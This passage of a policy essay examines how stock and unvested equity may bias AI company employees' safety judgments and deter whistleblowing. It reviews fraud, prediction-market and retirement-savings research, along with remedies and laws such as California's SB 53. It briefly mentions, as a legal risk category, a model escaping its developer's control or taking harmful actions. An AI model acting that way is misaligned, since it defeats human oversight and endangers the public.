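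Money clearly encouraged some employees to expose fraud. Under American law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money it recovers. This matters especially in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in healthcare and 14 percent in other industries. Those percentages imply 9 of 22 cases and 18 of 130. The sample is small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance. Three whistleblowers whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

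Healthcare workers might also speak up more because the work attracts conscientious people, or because they see more of what their managers do. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that employees in regulated industries generally exposed more fraud, and the gap between healthcare and other industries persisted when they accounted for layers of management. Weak lawsuits were also less common in healthcare, so the rewards don't seem to have led to many false accusations.

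If some employees speak up when they could gain money by it, some probably keep quiet when they could lose money. This indirectly supports Call and colleagues' conclusion, and the comparison behind it has fewer obvious problems than theirs.

Most whistleblowers could expect no reward. In 37 percent of the 27 employee cases (the paper also gives 45 percent), the employee stayed anonymous. Among those who gave their names, 82 percent said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities changed significantly. The whistleblowers had decided that speaking was worth the risk, so employees who kept quiet may have expected even worse.

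Shares might also encourage employees to expose fraud, because an owner has a reason to stop it before it destroys the company. Dyck and colleagues found that people with money at risk, such as shareholders and the analysts and auditors who work for them, were not especially likely to expose fraud. Including employees at companies where staff had large option holdings in this group didn't change the result. But the study counted holdings as large if they averaged more than $6,699 per employee. The average stake at Anthropic's listing was about 6,500 times that, so the study provides little evidence about employees who stand to make millions.

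### When losing a job becomes cheaper

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) used large increases in unemployment benefits to study whether fear of retaliation keeps employees from reporting problems. Higher benefits make it less costly to lose a job, but they give workers no new reason to think that their workplace is dangerous. After the increases, employees filed more safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were justified.

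The effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations, internal controls and monitoring, where retaliation seemed more likely, as one would expect if fear had been holding complaints back. But hard times could also explain the pattern, since governments may raise benefits when companies are more likely to cut corners on safety, and badly run companies might cut the most. Still, this is probably the best evidence from outside AI that the cost of losing a job affects whether employees speak up, and it doesn't depend on anyone's account of their own motives.

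Unvested equity has the opposite effect to an unemployment benefit, because it makes losing a job more expensive. Suppose a worker who earns $1,000 a week expects to spend 20 weeks unemployed if her employer fires her. Raising her benefit from $400 to $500 a week reduces her loss from $12,000 to $10,000. If a change of around $2,000 affects whether people report a hazard, $6 million of unvested equity could easily affect whether Joan does. The equity wouldn't matter to her 3,000 times as much as $2,000 would, since she has savings and could probably find another well-paid job.

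### Share prices and optimism at Google

The best evidence on employees' beliefs comes from Google, which let its employees bet on whether the company would meet goals such as deadlines and numbers of new customers. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a product launches on time. If the contract trades at 60 cents, traders put the chance at about 60 percent. Anyone who thinks that is too high can bet against it and profit if they are right, so the price should reflect what employees believe rather than what they think their managers want to hear.

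Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010) found in *Corporate prediction markets* that employees trading in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company. The markets at Google and two other companies still improved on experts' forecasts, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25 percent. The optimism at Google tended to shrink over time as experienced traders bet against it.

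The optimism rose and fell with Google's shares. In a later paper, *Stock Compensation and Employee Attention*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz report that a 2 percent rise in the share price, roughly a typical daily movement, went with prices 3 to 4 percentage points higher on contracts that paid if Google met its goals. They think the cause was mostly mood, because returns from two days earlier made no difference. If good news about the company had really made its goals easier to reach, the effect should have lasted.

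They also found that job satisfaction followed the share price more closely among employees with larger grants of stock and options. These employees did not react more strongly than others to the stock market as a whole, and a personality test showed no sign that Google had given more stock to moodier people. This suggests that the stock itself, rather than an excitable temperament, made them more sensitive to the share price, although Google didn't assign the stock at random.

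Employees gave lower scores to job candidates and to colleagues' ideas on days when the share price rose, so the rise did not make them more generous in every judgment. If safety evaluators behaved the same way, a rise in the share price could make them more optimistic about the business but slightly harsher about a particular model.

The size of an employee's stake doesn't seem to explain who was most optimistic. *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that new Google employees bet more optimistically in the company's internal prediction markets. Google had reduced its stock grants as it grew, so these employees tended to have less stock than longer-serving colleagues. Their optimism more likely came from inexperience, or from people joining companies they think will do well. This is mild evidence against the idea that early Anthropic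 employees, who have the most equity, will be the most optimistic about the company.

However, daily comparisons would miss a permanent bias. If owning stock always made employees 10 percentage points too optimistic, the error would be the same on good days and bad days, so comparing them would not reveal the bias.

### Retirement savings and Enron

Where employees put their savings also shows what they believe about their employer's shares. Shlomo Benartzi's *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001) studied American retirement plans that offered those shares as an investment. Employees put about 10 percent of the contributions they controlled into company stock at the companies whose shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and about 40 percent at those whose shares had done best. How much they put in did not predict how the shares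 would do next.

The employees Benartzi studied resemble the owners in the laboratory who overreacted to recent price changes, and working inside the company gave them no apparent advantage in judging what its shares were worth. But the good returns came before they decided to buy, so his results suggest that success makes employees confident and that confident employees buy stock. The results don't show that owning stock makes people confident.

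Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after an accounting fraud, is the best-known example of employees' misplaced confidence in their company. At the end of 2000, Enron shares made up about 60 percent of the assets in its employees' retirement plan, partly because the company paid its own contributions in stock. Employees who doubted the company but were afraid to say so could have quietly moved their own contributions elsewhere. Many employees left theirs in Enron shares, so they probably trusted the company. But most had no way of knowing about the fraud, and they might have trusted Enron just as much without owning its stock.

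Sherron Watkins, an Enron executive, became famous as its whistleblower, but Dyck and colleagues credit the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* with starting the scandal. They also report that when a *Fortune* reporter later asked critical questions, Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, complained to her managing editor that she was relying on a source who would profit if Enron's share price fell. Lay may have been right about the source's interests, but the doubts about Enron were justified.

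### What companies would lose without stock plans

Paying ordinary employees in stock may also make companies perform better, in which case ending it would make them perform worse. Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, found that companies whose staff options gave stronger incentives later had better operating performance. Because successful companies may grant more options, Hochberg and Lindsey used a statistical method that tries to isolate differences in incentives that the company's own prospects did not cause.

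The benefit was concentrated in companies that had fewer employees and more room to grow, and that gave stock options to staff at all levels. OpenAI and Anthropic fit most of this description, since they have few employees for their value and investors expect them to grow quickly. They might therefore lose more than most companies by giving up stock pay.

Hochberg and Lindsey's results also complicate the argument that one employee owns too little of a company to care about its value. They suggest that employees who all own options cooperate more and monitor one another. This could help a company when a colleague is lazy, but it could harm the public when a colleague wants to delay a release and the others pressure her to drop her objection.

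Some of the better performance that companies report may not be real. Holderness and colleagues found that companies with more staff options managed their earnings more, mainly through business decisions rather than accounting entries. A company might, for example, postpone research to make this quarter's profit look better at the expense of later ones. The link was weaker where outsiders monitored the company closely. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) suggests that monitors watch financial reporting more closely when ordinary employees receive a lot of equity.

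Postponing research is usually legal and hard for an outsider to criticize. In these respects, it resembles an AI company's decision about how long to test a model more than fraud does. But Holderness and colleagues studied what companies did, so their results don't show whether employees objected.

### How AI risk differs from accounting fraud

A bookkeeper who records fake sales knows they are false, and an auditor can check them. But an AI researcher who thinks her company is moving too fast may be objecting to a legal decision, and it may take years to find out whether she was right, if anyone ever does.

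Fraud studies are therefore better evidence about whether employees speak up than about how stock affects their judgment. When employees recognize a fraud and stay silent, the problem is mostly their reluctance to report it. The evidence in disputes over AI risk is often ambiguous, and in laboratory experiments, people assigned to one side of a dispute interpret ambiguous evidence in that side's favor. Equity could therefore affect AI employees' beliefs in ways that fraud research would not detect.

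Options probably also have a weaker effect on most criticism of AI companies than on whistleblowing about fraud, insofar as the effect depends on the share price. If Joan exposed a fraud and the price fell by 20 percent, she would lose $2 million of her $10 million stake. In the earlier example, ordinary criticism lowered the price by 0.01 percent and cost her $1,000. Revealing that the company had hidden a dangerous fault might be more like exposing a fraud. If the company had falsely told investors that it had run safety tests, that could itself be fraud, and the studies would apply directly.

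The finding that rewards encourage employees to speak is harder to apply to AI employees. The government pays healthcare whistleblowers out of the money it recovers, and a reckless but legal release gives it nothing to recover. Dyck and colleagues also think that 35 percent of the named whistleblowers in fraud cases may have spoken partly to avoid legal liability. An AI employee who says nothing about a risk that breaks no law usually has no such liability to avoid.

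Heese and Pérez-Cavazos's findings probably apply best to AI companies. They concern people who fear losing their jobs if they report a danger, and employees of an AI company could have that fear even if the company has broken no law and its share price would not fall. The main difference is that a factory worker can complain to an inspector who enforces written rules, while an AI employee may have nobody to complain to except her managers and the press. Fear could therefore prevent interviews and open letters rather than formal complaints.

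The Google results involve no wrongdoing, so they also apply to AI companies. But they concern short-term optimism about business goals. An employee could be overconfident about next quarter's sales and still think AI has a serious chance of killing everyone.

The fraud studies would be difficult to repeat at AI companies. Call and colleagues could start with a list of companies accused of misreporting and look for the ones where nobody had spoken up. Nobody can make a reliable list of AI companies that took unreasonable risks, so researchers couldn't tell employees who were hiding a problem from employees who had nothing to report. Researchers could study narrower questions with clear answers, such as whether a company ran the safety tests it had promised. If it hadn't, they could ask who knew, what each of them said, and how much equity each would have lost by leaving.

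## Ways to reduce the conflict

A company can ease the pressure on its employees' judgment by making their wealth depend less on its share price. To ease the pressure on their speech, it has to reduce what they would lose if it fired them or shut them out of share sales. It can do either without the other. Suppose again that Joan, the invented employee, has $4 million of vested shares and $6 million of unvested ones:

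| Arrangement | Her loss if the company's value falls 20% | Shares or deferred pay she loses if the company fires her |
|---|---|---|
| Present terms | $2 million | $6 million |
| She sells her vested shares | $1.2 million | $6 million |
| The company replaces her unvested shares with cash due on the same dates | $800,000 | $6 million |
| All her shares vest at once | $2 million | Nothing |
| She sells her vested shares, and an ordinary cash salary replaces the rest | Nothing | Nothing |

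Paying employees in deferred cash instead of equity would give them less reason to misjudge the company but leave them just as afraid of dismissal. Granting equity that vests immediately would make them less afraid of dismissal but leave them with as much reason to misjudge the company.

### Cash pay and faster vesting

Cash pay makes most sense for the few people who decide whether a model is safe to release, and a rich company could afford it. Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. If it had 200 such employees, paying each an extra $2 million in cash would cost $400 million a year, or 0.3 percent of that sum.

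Withholding equity from evaluators would make them harder to recruit. Few would happily give up the chance of a fortune like those of Anthropic's early hires while the colleagues whose work they check keep theirs, so the company might end up with less talented evaluators. Withholding equity would also remove a useful incentive, since shares give evaluators a reason to catch any fault that could ruin the company.

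The experiments suggest that paying employees in cash instead of equity would improve their judgment somewhat. Mayraz's forecasters tended to predict the prices that would earn them more money, so removing a financial stake should remove some bias. But in the experiment by Moore and colleagues, agents paid a flat fee still favored their own side by millions of dollars. An evaluator on a cash salary would still have loyalties to colleagues, a manager and a mission.

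If current staff were required to sell their shares, an early hire might owe tax on nearly the whole value of her stake. American federal officials who have to sell assets because of a conflict can postpone the capital gains tax by moving the money into approved investments, but employees of private companies have no such option.

Faster vesting would mainly make employees freer to speak up. The best evidence for this is indirect. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that workers filed more safety complaints when higher unemployment benefits reduced the income they would lose with their jobs. One of the main reasons companies grant shares is to keep staff from leaving, and shares that vested faster would no longer do much to keep them. OpenAI has already dropped its vesting cliff, but this helps only new employees, and each new grant creates more unvested equity.

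A narrower promise would cost less. A company could agree that if it fires someone within a year of her raising a safety concern, her next twelve months of shares vest anyway. If Joan's $6 million vests evenly over three years, this would protect $2 million of it. Some employees who expected dismissal would raise a weak concern to qualify. The company could still fire them, but an outside arbitrator might have to decide whether their concerns were sincere.

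### Share sales and trading plans

Regular share sales make it easier for current and former staff to speak freely only if the company can't exclude critics. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms and later gave former staff the same sales limits as current staff, and Anthropic's 2025 buyback also included former staff. Both companies still chose when to hold a sale and on what terms. A contract that fixed the dates and gave every holder the same rights would protect critics better than a policy would, but the company would give up some control over its cash and its list of shareholders.

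Letting employees sell shares can also improve their judgment, but only if they do sell, and the gains that early sellers at Anthropic missed may discourage others. A public listing makes employees less dependent on the company's permission to sell, but it doesn't remove this reluctance.

Employees can reduce a stake gradually through a preset trading plan, and small, frequent sales weaken the motive to delay bad news. Suppose an evaluator has arranged to sell $2.4 million of shares next month and finds a fault that would cut the price by 10 percent. Keeping the news quiet until after the sale would save her $240,000. If she had instead arranged to sell $100,000 a month for two years, a month's delay would save her only $10,000 in sale proceeds. However, smaller sales also leave her with a large stake for longer, so its influence on her judgment fades more slowly.

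### Overseers with no shares

Anthropic has given some power to people with no financial stake in it. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to have five trustees, who elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, so they would have to choose directors willing to do it (*Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, NDTV Profit). The Trust's original design also gave them advance notice of some important board decisions (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

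The trustees own no shares, which should help their judgment, but they depend on information from people who do. Before a new model's release, they receive reports on its capabilities and safeguards written by Anthropic's own staff. If an evaluator stopped testing too early, a trustee reading her report might never know. Trustees would be better informed if they could question evaluators in private and hire their own experts.

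Another concern is whether the Trust and the board have enough expertise in AI safety. thezvi considers the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The essay *What could be more topical on the EAF* makes a similar complaint about at least one director the Trust appointed. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. Both have run large organizations, but neither is known for work on AI safety.

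People with large stakes may also be able to overrule the trustees. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published before the listing, pointed out that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as letting the founders and employees together do this. The power has a legitimate use, since trustees can make mistakes too, but it means that the trustees, who hold no shares, have the final say only as long as the shareholders allow it.

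OpenAI's crisis of 2023 shows that staff can force independent directors to back down even without a formal vote. The independent directors who dismissed Altman held no equity in the company, but they gave way when most of the staff threatened to leave. The board might have done better if it had explained its reasons. Still, overseers who want to stop a release need enough staff support to withstand the reaction.

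### Pledges to charity

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth. According to The Free Press Journal, the company's filing describes the pledge more narrowly, as 80 percent of their personal Anthropic equity. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the pledge was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Each founder would give away about $16 billion and keep about $4 billion.

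If the founders mainly wanted money to spend on themselves, the pledge would change their incentives very little, because a person can buy nearly anything with either $20 billion or $4 billion. For a founder who has $20 billion in shares and gives away 80 percent, a 20 percent fall in the share price would take $800 million from the amount kept and $3.2 billion from the amount given away. The second loss could easily matter more to a founder who cares about the causes. The pledge makes greed a less likely motive for wanting a high share price, but the founders still have a reason to want one.

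The founders who pledged to give money away haven't yet given most of it. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". A founder who sold shares now and gave the cash to charity would reduce his stake more surely than one who promised to do so later.

Employees can make similar pledges, and about half do, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. The company matches these pledges three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for later hires. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's contribution could be about $53 billion. At the $95 share price used for those figures, employees have pledged about 240 million shares, equivalent to about 8 percent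 of the options and RSUs they hold. Most of their equity is therefore still meant for themselves.

Matching makes the effect on judgment more complicated. Suppose Joan works at Anthropic on the older terms and pledges half of her $4 million of vested shares. The company adds $6 million, so charities stand to receive $8 million. Leaving aside her unvested shares, a 20 percent fall in the price would affect her like this:

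| | She loses | Charities lose |
|---|---|---|
| Joan pledges nothing | $800,000 | Nothing |
| Joan means to give away $2 million, without a match | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Joan pledges $2 million, with the match | $400,000 | $1.6 million |

If Joan cares only about her own money, the pledge halves what she would lose on these shares from the fall. If she cares about a dollar for malaria nets as much as a dollar for herself, the pledge makes the fall matter two and a half times as much to her. So the same pledge could make one employee less biased and another more biased.

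Planning to give the money away may also make it easier to excuse a bad decision. Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating More When the Spoils Are Split*, found that people were more likely to cheat when someone else shared the proceeds. His experiments tested dishonesty rather than sincere beliefs, and the sums were small. But an employee who is uneasy defending a release to enrich herself might feel much better defending it to fund vaccines.

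The argument is weaker for a donor who wants to reduce the danger from AI. Suppose a hasty release would raise the share price by 20 percent and add $1.6 million to what Joan gives to safety research. She has a reason to favor the release only if she thinks the research would prevent more harm than the release would cause. If she estimated this honestly, she might well conclude that it would not. But the evidence is ambiguous, and that is when people are most prone to bias.

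Donations could also spread the conflict to outsiders. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and to groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money available. An organization that expects donated Anthropic shares has a reason to want their price high and to stay on good terms with the donors. So far, some people in AI safety still criticize Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who cofounded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that the company was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Charities could reduce their conflict by selling donated shares as soon as they are allowed to, though many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

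Pledges to donate shares do little to help employees speak freely, because they apply to vested shares, which the company should not be able to take back. They could even discourage employees from speaking if they fear losing the company's matching donation. A company could prevent this by promising in writing to honor the match for people who leave or criticize the company.

### Votes for employees who pledge

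Anthropic also gives some employees other than the founders Class E shares, which carry no right to profits and can vote on only a few matters. thezvi reports that an employee's votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity. According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, if fewer than three founders remain in their voting group for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company cancels the Class E shares without payment.

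Giving employees votes in proportion to the equity they pledge to donate may give more influence to those who care less about personal wealth. But the size of a pledge doesn't show how much the employee is sacrificing. Under the matching program, an early hire with $40 million of vested shares can pledge half, or $20 million, while a recent hire with $1 million vested can pledge only a quarter, or $250,000. The early hire would get 80 times as many votes, even though she would keep $20 million for herself.

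Judging by TechCrunch's estimates, about two-thirds of the pledged money comes from employees on the older, three-to-one terms. Those employees probably hold most of the votes. Many of them came from the AI safety community, which might make them more cautious about risk, but they also have the largest stakes. Giving each participating employee one vote would weaken the link between wealth and influence. It would also let newer employees outvote early ones, which the founders may not want.

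### Disclosure and recusal

Employees who speak publicly about AI risk or regulation should say whether they hold shares in an AI company. So should former employees who kept their shares, and critics who hold shares in a rival, as Coxon did when he criticized Anthropic. It would be enough for them to say roughly what fraction of their wealth depends on the company, whether they would lose any of it by leaving, and whether an agreement limits what they can say.

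Disclosure takes little effort and helps the audience more than the speaker, but it can backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* that advisers who had to disclose a conflict gave more biased advice, and their listeners didn't discount it enough.

Disclosure isn't enough when employees advise a government. American law already bars federal officials, including most part-time advisers, from working on a particular matter that affects their finances, unless they sell the asset or receive a waiver or exemption. For a matter involving specific companies, the usual exemption covers up to $15,000 of listed shares. The average stake at Anthropic's listing was almost 3,000 times that. OpenAI's shares aren't listed, so the exemption doesn't apply to them. The law doesn't cover employees who only testify to Congress or comment on a proposed rule, so for them disclosure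 is the more realistic remedy.

Recusal hardly works inside an AI company, because almost nobody would be left to make safety decisions if everyone who held shares withdrew from them. The nearest substitute is an evaluator who works inside the company but is employed by another organization, something thezvi expects Anthropic to accept. This arrangement could considerably improve the evaluator's judgment if her employer bans staff from holding AI shares. She might also speak more freely, because the company couldn't take away her pay. The company could still limit her access or refuse to have her back, and it would have to trust an outsider with its secrets.

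### What an interview answer can show

Anthropic also tries to hire people who care about more than money. Mills was the first to report that interviewers asked applicants about the stock going to zero for safety reasons. The details in that report make the question less of a formal test than later accounts suggest. Some applicants remembered only a vaguer question about safety decisions that might hurt revenue. A former employee said that Anthropic suggests interview questions but doesn't fully script them. Two others said that interviewers hadn't asked this one in the past, although 2025 posts on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, mention it.

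Job applicants can easily guess what an interviewer wants to hear when asked whether they would put safety ahead of their shares. Some pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. Suppose half of applicants would put safety first, and that 95 percent of them and 80 percent of the others give the desired answer. That answer then raises the chance that an applicant would put safety first from 50 to only 54 percent. A bad answer lowers it to 20 percent, so the question is more useful for rejecting applicants than for identifying committed ones.

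Asking candidates how they would feel if their stock went to zero may also screen out the wrong people. In an unverified post on Blind, one candidate wrote that they had admitted they would not be happy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like this. If the story is true, the candidate told a prospective employer something unwelcome when lying would have been easy and profitable. Safety evaluators have to be willing to do the same. A company that rewards the expected answer could end up with less frank staff.

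Even a sincere answer is only a prediction. Xataka's *En las entrevistas de Anthropic preguntan qué harías* argues that saying yes is easy in an interview and harder once the stock trades and a rival offers twice the pay. The answer also reveals more about a candidate's feelings than their judgment. Someone could accept losing everything for the sake of safety and still be slow to see when that was necessary. Moore and colleagues suspect that people who believe in their side are more easily biased than people who are there for the pay, so hiring for commitment might make the problem worse.

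A candidate's past choices are better evidence. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its offers, so someone who turned down a higher offer elsewhere to join has given up money. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that Amodei wants recruits to explain such decisions to the companies they reject. But Anthropic's shares have risen so fast that its lower offer could have looked like the better investment. If an applicant once criticized an employer and suffered for it, that is stronger evidence that she would speak up again.

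### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws are remedies for speech. They can't help an employee who has sincerely persuaded herself that a dangerous model is safe. Most were also written with fraud and other illegal acts in mind, which leaves gaps for AI:

| Law | Status | Does it cover lawful but dangerous conduct? | Does it cover lost equity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, but only for some safety staff and the gravest risks | It bans retaliation without mentioning equity |
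| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A bill in Congress | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | Probably, through damages |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | In force since 2011 | No, unless it may also break securities law | No, it gives the employee no compensation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | In force since 2002, mainly for listed companies | No, unless it involves fraud or a breach of SEC rules | Probably, since it aims to make the employee whole |

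SB 53 comes closest to what the "Right to Warn" signers asked for. It bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing a covered employee who reports a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that anyone broke a law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control.

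The law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. An evaluator qualifies, but an engineer who happens to find the same problem may not, and would then have to rely on older California law, which protects employees who report suspected illegality. A covered employee can report to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

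Suppose Joan is an evaluator and Anthropic fires her after she reports a dangerous release to the attorney general. Under SB 53, she has to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. Losing her $6 million of unvested shares would be part of the harm, but SB 53 doesn't specify how a court should value that loss. The law is less clear about retaliation after she has left, such as keeping her out of a tender offer. From 2027, the attorney general has to publish yearly summaries of employees' reports, which should show whether people use the law.

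The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect many more people. Senator Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements, introduced it with colleagues from both parties in May 2025. It would cover employees and contractors throughout the industry who report a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to the public. Someone who won a case could get their job back, along with damages and twice the pay they lost. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to waive these rights or force disputes into arbitration, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

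SEC Rule 21F-17, which whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking, bans both private and listed companies from impeding reports to the SEC. The rule doesn't compensate an employee who loses her shares, although a separate law offers double back pay to people whose employers punish them for reporting to the SEC. Neither helps an employee who thinks a model release is reckless but lawful, unless the company also misled investors.

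A listing makes that exception more important. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud or breaches of SEC rules to the government or to a supervisor. Anthropic's staff gained this protection with the November listing. Staff at xAI should have it too, because SpaceX is listed and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*, owns xAI. OpenAI's employees won't have it until OpenAI lists.

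Anthropic's prospectus lists among its risk factors that its models may take harmful actions. Describing such a risk as a mere possibility could mislead investors if staff knew it had already caused serious harm. In 2021, a federal appeals court let a claim of this kind proceed against Alphabet over a privacy flaw in one of its products. An employee who reports a safety problem that the company has misrepresented to investors may therefore have legal protection. The act would not protect her if the company had told investors the truth and released the model anyway.

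These laws protect employees who report to officials or managers, but none reliably protects those who go to the press. In 2011, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in a case against Boeing that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect two auditors who had spoken to a newspaper. An AI employee who published a warning like Coxon's while still employed could therefore lose her job and her unvested shares, even if everything she wrote was true.
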